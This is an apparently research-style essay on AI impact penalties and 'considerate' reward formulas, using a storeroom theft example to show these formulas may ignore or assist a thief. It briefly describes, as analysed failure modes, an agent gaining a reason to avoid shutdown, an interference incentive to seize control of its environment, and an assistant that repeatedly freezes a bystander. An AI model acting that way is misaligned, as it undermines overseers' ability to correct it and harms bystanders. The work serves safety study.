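The same reasoning applies beyond Sushi, to any two environments whose states and actions can be paired so that paired actions always lead to paired states. Their starting states and baseline policies must also be paired. The agent then needs the same number of steps to reach a goal in one environment as to reach the paired goal in the other, so every $V_i$ is the same. A uniform set of tasks also gives paired goals equal weight, so the penalties and the policy rankings they produce must be the same. Any formula that uses only the transitions, a baseline and a uniform set of tasks must therefore penalize the thief and the diner equally.

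In a detailed model, the thief's and diner's environments would not match, because real thieves hide, run when a light comes on, and leave an owner searching for the parcel. The penalties could then differ, but nothing in the formula makes that difference favour the owner. Proposition 2 also covers every deterministic environment, including those that don't resemble a restaurant. Any trouble the theft causes later also occurs in the reference agent's world, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it.

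A better defence of the baseline is that nobody intended it to describe what ought to happen. In the future-tasks paper it represents what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. Krakovna told AXRP that the task reward should specify what to do and the impact measure what to avoid. This split answers the complaint that the penalty gives the robot no reason to stop a thief, but it doesn't justify the result in the storeroom table, where the robot loses reward for succeeding.

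### What would distinguish the thief from the diner

The missing information is whether the person is entitled to what they are taking. In the earlier relative-reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues kept that kind of information in a separate performance score, which represented their true preferences and was hidden from the agent. They used the score to choose $\beta$ and judge the results. In Sushi, removing the dish counted as a failure. If a thief were at the end of the belt, they would reverse the score, but the agent would still receive the same rewards.

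The task reward can supply the information. MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, a software version of the vase world, gives the agent a reward of 50 the first time it takes the vase off the belt unbroken. The software also labels each state as "on belt", "off belt" or "broken" and records a cost of 1 for "broken". A designer could add a "stolen" label in the same way, but although the state shows whether a vase is broken, it may not show whether a person carrying a parcel out of a storeroom owns it.

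Describing the world in more detail would not by itself give the thief and the diner different penalties. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that matter to people, such as whether a vase is green or red. Recording whether the owner agreed to the removal would distinguish the diner from the thief. But a uniform set of tasks weights states with and without the owner's agreement equally, so both would still get the same penalty.

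Both of the Krakovna papers suggest learning the weights on goals from human feedback. Without a baseline, unequal weights can distinguish the thief from the diner. In the two-state example, the designer could make "sandwich eaten" more than 100 times as likely a goal as "sandwich on the plate" while giving "parcel on the shelf" and "thief has the parcel" equal weight. The robot would then stop the thief and let the diner eat. But the designer would need suitable weights for everything that people may legitimately eat, move or use up, and the penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

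With a baseline, no choice of weights gives the robot a reason to intervene, because Proposition 2 holds for every $F$. Weights can, however, remove the penalty for intervening. If the goal "thief has the parcel" has zero weight, all three totals in the storeroom table become zero. A guard robot would then lock the door for even a small task reward, but a cleaning robot would be indifferent to locking it.

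To give the cleaning robot a reason to act, the designer has to change the baseline. One option is an entitlement baseline, in which the thief takes nothing. Another is a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes as a standard of performance. It compares the agent with one that always delegates to a human. If the human in charge would have locked the door, a robot that stood by would fall short of that standard.

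### When the theft is only likely

Proposition 2 does not cover worlds with randomness, where the future-task reward can make a robot help a thief. Suppose the thief searches the storeroom once and finds the parcel with probability $p$ if the robot does nothing. The robot can instead lock the door, which makes the theft impossible, or put the parcel in plain view, which makes it certain. The thief then leaves for good, so the parcel stays either safe or stolen.

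The published algorithm simulates the reference agent's world with separate random outcomes. The robot gets credit for a task only if both agents can complete it, so in this example its expected credit is the probability that the two worlds end the same way.

| Robot's action | Expected credit | Unlikely theft, $p = 0.1$ | Likely theft, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
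| Lock the door | $1-p$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Leave the parcel in view | $p$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The robot does best by making the likelier outcome certain. It locks out a thief who would probably have failed and helps one who would probably have succeeded. It would treat a diner the same way, keeping food from someone who was unlikely to find it.

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that comparing with an average causes problems. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. They suggest comparing the agent's world with what would have happened on that occasion, by giving both simulations the same random seed (the number that fixes the chance events). That would restore the deterministic result, including its indifference to theft, but they don't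 know how to do it outside a simulator.

Lindner and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for chaotic environments, where any action changes the details of what follows. Following Armstrong and Levinstein, they would compare the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline. Standing by would then never incur a penalty. Locking the door would change the probability of theft from $p$ to zero, so a simple measure of the difference would give a penalty of $p$. The robot would no longer gain by helping the thief, but its penalty for stopping the likely theft would be nine times its penalty for stopping the unlikely one.

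### Choosing where the comparison starts

An inaction baseline can start at the beginning of the episode or at the agent's latest step. The first version compares the present with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the episode began. The stepwise version, which AUP uses, assumes that the agent acted as it did before its latest step and did nothing on that step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both, along with the starting-state baseline, in an earlier version of Sushi and in a vase world where the agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The results below are for discounted relative reachability.

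| Baseline | Sushi, where the agent should not intervene | Vase, where it should |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Of the three baselines, only the starting-state baseline gives a robot a reason to stop a thief even without a task reward. It might suit a storeroom where nothing should change overnight. But in the morning, the robot would have the same reason to stop the owner from collecting a parcel. In a note added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna also warned that an agent with an interference incentive may try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable.

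When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so every further step with it intact counted as a departure from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A guard robot that receives a single reward for locking the thief out could likewise collect it and then unlock the door.

The future-tasks paper proposes to prevent offsetting by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so the guard would earn reward for as long as the parcel was safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this may also outweigh the penalty for other damage. Rewarding the agent this way also gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would end the reward.

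The baseline world also becomes less relevant the longer the robot runs. After the robot has prevented one theft, the baseline still describes a storeroom that the thief has emptied. The penalty then doesn't discourage the robot from crushing anything the thief would have taken, since the reference agent can't use those things in the baseline either. Naiff and Goel add that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. They therefore prefer offsetting over a short period, such as closing a door on the way out, to offsetting over a long one.

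The stepwise version avoids offsetting by starting a new comparison after every action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it, partly because it avoids penalizing one action several times and partly because doing nothing never incurs a penalty. But the stepwise version also removes the agent's reason to undo dangers it has created. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. On AXRP, Krakovna also mentioned burglars as a possible result.

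Suppose a parcel is safe inside a house while the door is shut, but a thief will take it if the door is left open. Let $c$ be the penalty for losing the parcel. When the robot opens the door, the stepwise version predicts what will happen if the robot then does nothing, and it imposes $c$ immediately. The next comparison starts with the door open, so the theft is now the default outcome and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door doesn't cancel the first penalty, and under an absolute-change formula it adds another $c$, because saving the parcel is now a change from the default.

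| Baseline | Open the door and leave it open | Open the door and close it again |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, absolute change | $c$ | $2c$ |
| Stepwise, losses only | $c$ | at least $c$ |
| Inaction from the start | $c$ | about 0 |

With inaction from the start as the baseline, the robot compares the result with what would have happened if it had never opened the door. The parcel would have been safe, so the robot has a reason to close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend using this baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting.

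This choice makes the robot responsible only for thefts it made possible. If the owner left the door open before the robot started work, the theft is already part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to close the door.

The baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the agent's world with one in which nobody ever switched it on, while the Krakovna papers usually compare it with one in which the agent is switched on but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Suppose the sight of a robot in the doorway would scare the thief away. If the baseline is an idle robot in the doorway, the parcel is safe by default, and a robot that wanders off is penalized for the theft that follows. The robot can leave without penalty if the baseline is a house with no working robot, because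 the theft happens there too.

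## Penalties on other agents' options

If a tall robot puts the salt on the top shelf, the next cook may be too short to reach it. A penalty on the robot's own abilities doesn't count this effect, because the robot can still reach the salt. To penalize such effects, a formula has to include what other agents can achieve. In the storeroom example, this includes what both the owner and the thief can achieve, unless the designer specifies otherwise.

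### The considerate reward

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the robot finishes its task before anyone else acts. The others then follow fixed policies, so they neither learn nor negotiate. The robot doesn't know exactly what they want. Its designer therefore supplies a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each one. These functions can belong to different people, or they can be several guesses about the same person. The robot's reward becomes

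$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the robot's own task reward, and a terminal state is one in which its task has ended. The function $F$ rates how good that terminal state is for the others. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the robot's own reward and the others' prospects, respectively. If $\alpha_2$ is zero, the robot ignores everyone else.

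$F$ has three versions, and a small test shows how they differ. Six agents enter a grid one at a time, each through its own door. Each wants to play with a doll and then exit through the same door. The considerate agent goes first, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10$, and has to decide where to leave the doll.

| Version | $F(\mathcal{V},P,s')$ | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
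| Expected return | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | As close as possible to most of the others |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses against the initial state | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$ | Where it found it |

The third version penalizes only losses, measured against the initial state, $s_0$. Moving the doll would leave one of the other agents worse off. An agent that considers only its own future abilities leaves the doll by its own door, and an agent with no extra reward carries it away.

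When each agent $i$ has its own caring coefficient $\alpha_i$, the term $\alpha_2 F$ becomes the sum of the agents' expected returns, each multiplied by that agent's $\alpha_i$.

The robot receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may have a reason never to finish if it expects the term to be very negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected-return version if there is no discounting, every step gives the robot a negative reward, and some policy always reaches an end. The negative rewards from going on forever would then add up without limit.

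### Four tests in a kitchen

The published version of the paper tests the expected-return formula in a simulated kitchen, with both coefficients set to 1. The robot cooks first and someone else cooks afterwards. Each cell in the table gives the number of extra steps the robot takes, followed by the number of extra steps the next cook needs. ∞ means the next cook cannot finish.

| Robot's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
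|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Task and its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Task and the next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the robot has to close the fridge or the remaining ingredients will spoil. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy, so the robot must disinfect the kitchen after wiping it down. In Salt, the robot has to choose a shelf that a shorter person can reach. The robot that considered only its own abilities did worse in two of these three tests, which supports measuring other people's abilities.

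In Cookies, the formula gives the robot an incentive to actively help. The robot turns on an oven it isn't using so that the next cook can start baking two steps sooner. This doesn't prevent any harm, since the next cook could have managed without the help.

### Sharing a key

The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* also has an experiment in which two agents act at the same time in a grid with a toolshed, a supply of wood and a locked factory. Each agent has to collect a hammer, some wood and the key, make a box in the factory, and leave. The only key starts near the entrance, and an agent that has finished with it can put it back there or at a second storage place near the exit.

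The second agent follows a fixed rule. Until it has made a box, it looks for the key, then the hammer, then the wood. If it has everything else but the key is missing, it goes to the storage place near the exit and waits. After making its box, it returns the key and leaves. Each agent loses 1 point for every step, and the second agent loses 100 points if it can never get the key.

The considerate agent learns its policy from its own reward plus a share of the second agent's:

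$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s').$$

This formula uses the other agents' rewards at each step, while the kitchen formula uses their value functions at the end. $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that agent $i$ has reward function $r^{(i)}_j$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues kept $\alpha_1$ at 1 and varied $\alpha_2$, the coefficient for the second agent.

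| $\alpha_2$ | What the considerate agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key costs the considerate agent 1, because its reward falls from −24 to −25. The second agent gains 90, because its reward rises from −123 to −33. Returning the key is therefore worthwhile when

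$$-25 - 33\alpha_2 > -24 - 123\alpha_2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 90\,\alpha_2 > 1.$$

Letting the second agent go first leaves the considerate agent another 8 worse off and the second agent 8 better off, so it becomes worthwhile when $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1.

The penalty works very well when two workers share a key. A coefficient just above 0.011 is enough to stop the first worker from doing serious harm to the second, and it raises their combined score by 89 points.

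### When the second agent is a burglar

Now suppose the factory is someone's house, and the second agent wants the key to burgle it. If the burglar moves by the same rule and receives the same rewards, no number in the table changes. The formula includes how much the second agent gains from having the key, but not what the key is for. A robot with a coefficient of 0.02 spends a step leaving the key for the burglar, and a robot with a coefficient above 1 stands aside so that the burglar can use it first.

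In another version of the experiment, the second agent arrives only after the first has left. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised the caring coefficient, the first agent began to return the key. Eventually it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the next agent would enter. The same behavior would help a burglar by leaving the house key near the gate and the tools at the house.

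The owner is missing from this calculation, and a sensible designer would add them. Let $L$ be what the owner loses in the burglary, and let $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ be the coefficients for the burglar and the owner. The robot now returns the key when

$$90\,\alpha_b > 1 + \alpha_o L.$$

If both coefficients are 1, the robot keeps the key from the burglar only if the owner would lose more than 89. The owner often would, because a thief who resells a parcel for a fraction of its price gains less than the owner loses. A robot that adds up everyone's returns will therefore stop many thefts. But it would stop them because they are inefficient, and it would help with any theft in which the thief wants the goods badly enough.

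The comparison also depends on numbers that have no common unit. The burglar's gain of 90 comes mostly from the 100 points the experimenters chose to deduct for failure. If they had chosen 1,000, the owner would need to lose more than 989. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this.

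The worst-case version can favour the burglar even more. Suppose that the robot must decide where to leave the key when it finishes, that the owner would lose 100, and that the two people's returns are as follows.

| Robot's choice | Burglar's return | Owner's return | Sum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | −123 | 0 | −123 | −123 |
| Return the key | −33 | −100 | −133 | −100 |

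A robot that maximizes the sum keeps the key. A robot that maximizes the worst case returns it, because a burglar who can't get into the house is worse off than an owner who has lost 100. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, suggests a related rule, the generalized Gini function, which gives larger caring coefficients to agents with lower expected returns. Under that rule, frustrating the burglar would increase the burglar's caring coefficient. The paper also suggests combining the value functions within a subgroup by a vote. A gang could then outvote one owner, although honest residents would probably outvote one burglar.

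The losses version does better in one respect. If the house is locked at the start and the burglar has no way in, the robot gets no credit for opening it. But this version still protects opportunities the burglar already has. If the key is hanging by the entrance at the start, a robot that takes it away loses reward for making the burglar's prospects worse.

A considerate robot can also keep a burglar's beliefs true. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), the next person in the kitchen can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't know what the robot did. A robot that pursued only its own task put all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard. As a result, a person looking for the dishes lost 7 extra points, and someone who would check only one cupboard couldn't complete the task. The considerate robot gave up 4 points to put everything back where the person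 expected it. If that person were a burglar, the robot would put the valuables back where the burglar expected them and would count hiding them as a harm.

The same paper suggests deriving the distribution over value functions from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The distribution would still include the burglar's goals, because a robot that saw the burglar try the door every night would infer a strong interest in what is behind it and try to serve that interest too.

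### Goal side effects

Another way to protect people's options is to count the goals that a plan leaves them unable to achieve. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, develops this idea for symbolic planning, in which a program describes the world as a list of facts and searches for a sequence of actions that makes certain facts true.

A goal $G$ is achievable by agent $i$ in state $s$ if some sequence of agent $i$'s own actions leads from $s$ to a state that satisfies $G$. The robot's plan $\pi$ has a goal side effect on agent $i$ if the agent could achieve $G$ in the initial state $s_0$ but can no longer achieve it in the state $s_\pi$ that the plan leaves behind. The designer lists the goals to protect in a set $H$, including only goals that their agents could achieve at the start, and gives each one a weight $w$. A plan's score is the total weight of the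 goals that it blocks:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\;\mathbb{1}\big[G \text{ is unachievable by } i \text{ in } s_\pi\big].$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A goal-preserving plan completes the robot's task with the lowest possible score.

The main illustration is a robot truck that drives to a factory through the habitat of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily square. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares on its way. Under a standard plan, the truck drives straight to the factory and blocks all three goals, while under the goal-preserving plan it cleans selected squares and blocks only one.

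Klassen and colleagues also tried a plan that changed as few facts as possible. It reduced unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. This is good evidence for looking at effects on others directly, although doing so takes more computation. The planner took 38 seconds to find the goal-preserving plan, compared with half a second for the standard one.

Suppose the storeroom door starts open and the robot's task is to sweep the floor. The robot can lock the door on its way out or leave it open. The owner has a key, and the thief doesn't. The set $H$ contains the goal "have the parcel" for the owner and for the thief, each with weight 1.

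| Robot's plan | Can the thief get the parcel? | Can the owner get the parcel? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep and lock the door | No | Yes | 1 |
| Sweep and leave the door open | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The goal-preserving planner leaves the door open. Locking it would block one of the thief's goals, while leaving it open blocks none of the owner's, since the owner could still walk in and pick up the parcel. The planner would also leave the door open if the owner's goal were "the parcel is on the shelf", because the parcel is there when the robot leaves and the owner can achieve that goal by doing nothing.

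The robot would lock the door if its task required a locked door, because the planner considers only plans that complete the task. If the door starts locked, the thief's goal is already unachievable and doesn't belong in $H$, so the robot incurs no penalty for locking up. But it also incurs no penalty if it unlocks the door to get in and leaves it open afterwards.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure what will happen next could set each weight to the probability that a particular agent with a particular goal will act next. This is reasonable for roommates sharing a kitchen, but in the storeroom it penalizes the robot more for locking the door when a theft is more likely. If the next person to arrive is the thief with probability 0.9, locking the door has a penalty of 0.9, and leaving it open still has a penalty of zero.

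### Why the theft is missing from the plan

The definition overlooks the theft because it relies on the two-phase assumption, a simplification used in most of this group's work. Under this assumption, the robot first carries out its plan, and then one other agent acts alone. The planner separately evaluates what the thief and the owner could each do in the storeroom after the robot leaves, but not what the owner could do after the thief has been there.

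To calculate the score, the planner saves a copy of the state that the robot's finished plan produces. It then lets one of the other agents try to achieve one of its goals, resets the world to the saved copy, and moves on to the next goal. If the thief takes the parcel in one trial, the planner puts it back on the shelf before the owner's trial begins.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge both parts of the problem. They call their treatment of side effects somewhat myopic because it covers only goals that someone pursues immediately after the robot's plan, not sequences of goals. They also say it doesn't cover agents who operate at the same time as the robot. In their ethical statement, they warn that a robot protecting one set of goals could disrupt other goals that nobody listed.

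The *Be Considerate* preprint likewise concedes that the real world doesn't generally run in two stages. It suggests that the assumption may be a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are away. That may be true for cleaning, but an empty house also attracts burglars, and a burglar may come in before the residents do.

The considerate reward can partly avoid this problem. Its value functions can average over the situations in which later activity might begin, so a designer could define the owner's value function to include the possibility that a thief gets there first. An open door would then lower the owner's expected return. The definition of a goal side effect cannot be adjusted this way, because it depends only on what an agent's own actions could achieve.

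Dropping the two-phase assumption would not be enough to protect the owner. Suppose the planner predicted that the thief would reach an open storeroom before the owner. Leaving the door open would then block the owner's goal, and locking it would block the thief's. Each action would score 1, so with equal weights the planner would be indifferent between them. The experiment with the key supports the same conclusion, since both agents act at once and the robot still hands over the key. To protect the owner, the formula has to represent the theft and also give the thief's interest in it less weight than the owner's interest in preventing it.

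### Measures that ignore what people want

Several later proposals measure something useful for almost any goal, such as freedom of movement or influence over what happens next, so they do not need a list of other people's goals.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, have an agent judge another's situation by imagining itself in the same place. The agent learns Q-values for $N$ random goals from its own experience. It then receives an extra reward for improving the other's position $s^{\text{other}}$ compared with doing nothing:

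$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\Big).$$

The test environment comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns its task reward by reaching a goal square quickly. It can also smash vats, some of which contain a trapped person, but the damage is permanent. An agent that steps into a vat gets stuck too, so it learns from experience how bad being trapped is. The table shows how often the agent rescued the trapped person in the four layouts that had one.

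| Layout | Task and side-effect penalty | Task, penalty and credit for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Vat on the direct route | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Vat to one side | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped arrangement | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Detour needed to spare a second vat | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The side-effect penalty counts only losses, and it prevented almost all rescues because each one meant breaking a vat. This result matters for any proposal to stop a robot from helping thieves by removing all credit for helping, because the same credit makes the robot rescue people.

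Tong and colleagues' agent doesn't need to know other agents' rewards, which they see as an advantage over the considerate reward. In the storeroom, though, the agent couldn't tell an owner from a thief. If someone had locked a thief in, the agent would have a strong reason to break down the door, just as it would for a trapped child. It would have a weaker reason not to lock a thief out, because losing access to one room affects few of the random goals. So the measure correctly ranks locking a thief in as worse than locking one out, but it still counts locking one out as a small harm.

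Influence over events has the same limitation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* trains an assistant to help one user in a small grid that also contains a bystander. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on which actions it could take. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96%. The highest rate occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, which it did repeatedly when the bystander got near the user.

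The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. If the user is an owner and the bystander a thief, this remedy gives the thief more influence at the owner's expense, even though the owner may want the thief frozen. The researchers weighted the two people equally and noted that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

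A more recent proposal makes equal treatment a requirement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a robot that tries to increase human power and deliberately forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. They define the power of person $h$ as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_h^g$ is the discounted probability that the person attains goal $g$, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has power $\log_2 k$. The power of everyone together is

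$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ makes the total more sensitive to people who have little power. One axiom behind this formula is anonymity, which means the total depends on how much power people have, not on who they are.

Suppose the owner can attain 16 goals and the thief only 4, all with certainty, and the parcel is worth one goal to whoever has it. With $\xi = 1$, the totals are as follows.

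| What the robot does | Owner's goals | Thief's goals | Total power $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the thief take the parcel | 15 | 4 | 1.66 |
| Locks the thief out | 16 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Locks the thief in | 16 | 1 | −0.09 |

The robot would let the thief take the parcel, because one option matters more to someone who has few. If the thief had 16 goals and the owner 4, it would lock the door. Some people would defend this as redistribution, but few owners would buy such a robot. The example covers only a single moment, whereas the full objective also adds up power over time and can take social norms into account. Heitzig and Potham argue that this objective would lead a robot to follow relevant norms and protect people from harm. The robot might therefore have a reason to lock the door if the thief would go on to rob many other people. But it would still be adding up options, and a single theft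 from someone who has plenty would tend to increase the total.

A robot can defend someone without knowing anybody's goals if its designer chooses whom it should defend. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a game of tag in which several pursuers chase one agent, the leader, and three helpers join in. Apart from a small penalty for leaving the playing area, the helpers' only reward is the leader's "immediate choice", which measures how evenly the leader's policy spreads probability over the available moves. Immediate choice is low when the pursuers are close and higher when the leader has several ways to escape.

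The helpers learned to get in the pursuers' way. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the leader had no helpers or helpers that moved at random. These helpers also did better than helpers that received the leader's reward. This is probably because the amount of choice the leader has changes at every step, while the leader is caught too rarely to give helpers as much to learn from. Blocking the pursuers carried no penalty, since the helpers' reward did not include the pursuers' options.

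The method depends on choosing the right leader. If the leader were a burglar and the pursuers were police, the helpers would learn to obstruct the police. Maximizing the leader's choice can also work against the leader. In another experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a narrow corridor. Under some settings that measured choice only a short way ahead, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer moves inside.

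## Calculating which formulas leave the thief alone

Whether a robot stops a theft depends on its formula and on how much each person stands to gain or lose. To make the formulas easy to compare, this section uses one set of invented figures for the storeroom.

The guard robot receives a reward of 10 if the parcel is saved. It loses 3 for locking the thief out, because it has to reach the door first, but only 1 for locking the thief in. The last two columns show each person's attainable utility.

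| Situation | Robot's reward minus cost | Owner | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 80 | 60 |
| Robot does nothing | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Robot locks the thief out | 7 | 80 | 40 |
| Robot locks the thief in | 9 | 80 | 0 |

The owner loses 60 in the theft. A lock-out deprives the thief of 20, the value of the chance to take the parcel, and a lock-in deprives the thief of everything. A robot that followed only its task reward would lock the thief in, because the reward is 9 for a lock-in and 7 for a lock-out. A good formula must therefore leave the robot willing to act but make it prefer the lock-out, which is milder.

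### Scores under five formulas

Two of the five formulas are impact penalties with an inaction baseline, applied here to the two people's attainable utilities instead of the robot's own. The other three are the versions of the considerate reward from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. I use no discounting and set all weights to 1, so a point of anyone's utility counts as much as a point of task reward.

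| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, losses only | 0 | 7 − 20 = −13 | 9 − 60 = −51 | Do nothing |
| Inaction baseline, absolute change | 0 | 7 − 60 − 20 = −73 | 9 − 60 − 60 = −111 | Do nothing |
| Plain sum of returns | 20 + 60 = 80 | 7 + 80 + 40 = 127 | 9 + 80 + 0 = 89 | Lock out |
| Worst case | min(20, 60) = 20 | 7 + min(80, 40) = 47 | 9 + min(80, 0) = 9 | Lock out |
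| Initial state, losses only | 20 + 60 = 80 | 7 + 80 + 40 = 127 | 9 + 80 + 0 = 89 | Lock out |

Only comparisons within a row matter. An inaction baseline already includes the owner's loss, so preventing that loss does not reduce the losses-only penalty and adds 60 to the absolute-change penalty. The other three formulas compare the owner's 80 with the 20 that the theft would leave, and the difference is large enough to justify locking the door.

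All five formulas rank the lock-out above the lock-in, while the task reward ranks them the other way. Even the two formulas that fail to protect the parcel protect the thief from imprisonment.

The plain sum and the initial-state version give the same score because nobody ends up better off than at the start. If the robot could also raise the owner's value to 100, say by delivering the parcel, the plain sum would add another 20, while the initial-state version would add nothing.

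If the robot notices the thief too late to lock the door from outside, it can only lock the thief in or do nothing. Under the plain sum, it locks the thief in, which scores 89 against 80 for doing nothing. Under the worst-case formula, it does nothing, which scores 20 against 9 for locking the thief in. A cleaning robot earns no reward for the parcel but still incurs the penalties. Under the plain sum, it would lock the thief out if it could, which scores 117 against 80 for doing nothing. It would not lock the thief in, because without the guard's reward of 10 that scores only 79.

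### If the model leaves out the theft

These results assume that the robot's model of the world predicts the theft. Suppose it doesn't, and instead predicts that the owner's value stays at 80 when the robot does nothing.

| Formula | Do nothing | Lock out | Lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, losses only | 0 | −13 | −51 |
| Inaction baseline, absolute change | 0 | −13 | −51 |
| Plain sum of returns | 80 + 60 = 140 | 127 | 89 |
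| Worst case | min(80, 60) = 60 | 47 | 9 |
| Initial state, losses only | 80 + 60 = 140 | 127 | 89 |

Now the robot leaves the thief alone under every formula. It still predicts that locking the door will make the thief lose 20, but it no longer predicts any benefit to the owner.

A designer can easily make this mistake, because the two-phase assumption evaluates each person's options separately. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution over value functions may lead the robot to fail other people or even harm them. In the storeroom, the thief's value function can be perfectly accurate, but the owner's is wrong because it leaves out what the thief will do.

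The robot doesn't need to be certain of the theft. If it expects one with probability $q$, the owner's value after doing nothing is $80 - 60q$. The plain sum then favours a lock-out when

$$127 > 140 - 60q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{13}{60} \approx 0.22.$$

The worst-case formula needs a probability above 0.55.

Heitzig and Potham's published method would tend to underestimate $q$. To calculate what one person can achieve, they assume that this person pursues a particular goal, but they average everyone else's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. A robot using this method would therefore calculate the thief's prospects assuming the thief is determined to steal the parcel, but calculate the owner's by averaging over all the goals the visitor might have. If one in ten of those goals led to a theft, $q$ would be 0.1, and a robot that combined this average with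 the plain sum would do nothing.

Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce world models that are convenient but inaccurate, especially in predicting human behaviour. In the storeroom example, a robot that believes the visitor is harmless expects a score of 140 for doing nothing, while one that foresees the theft can expect at most 127. If training adjusted the world model to raise the expected score, it would favour the belief that the visitor is harmless.

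### The condition for intervening

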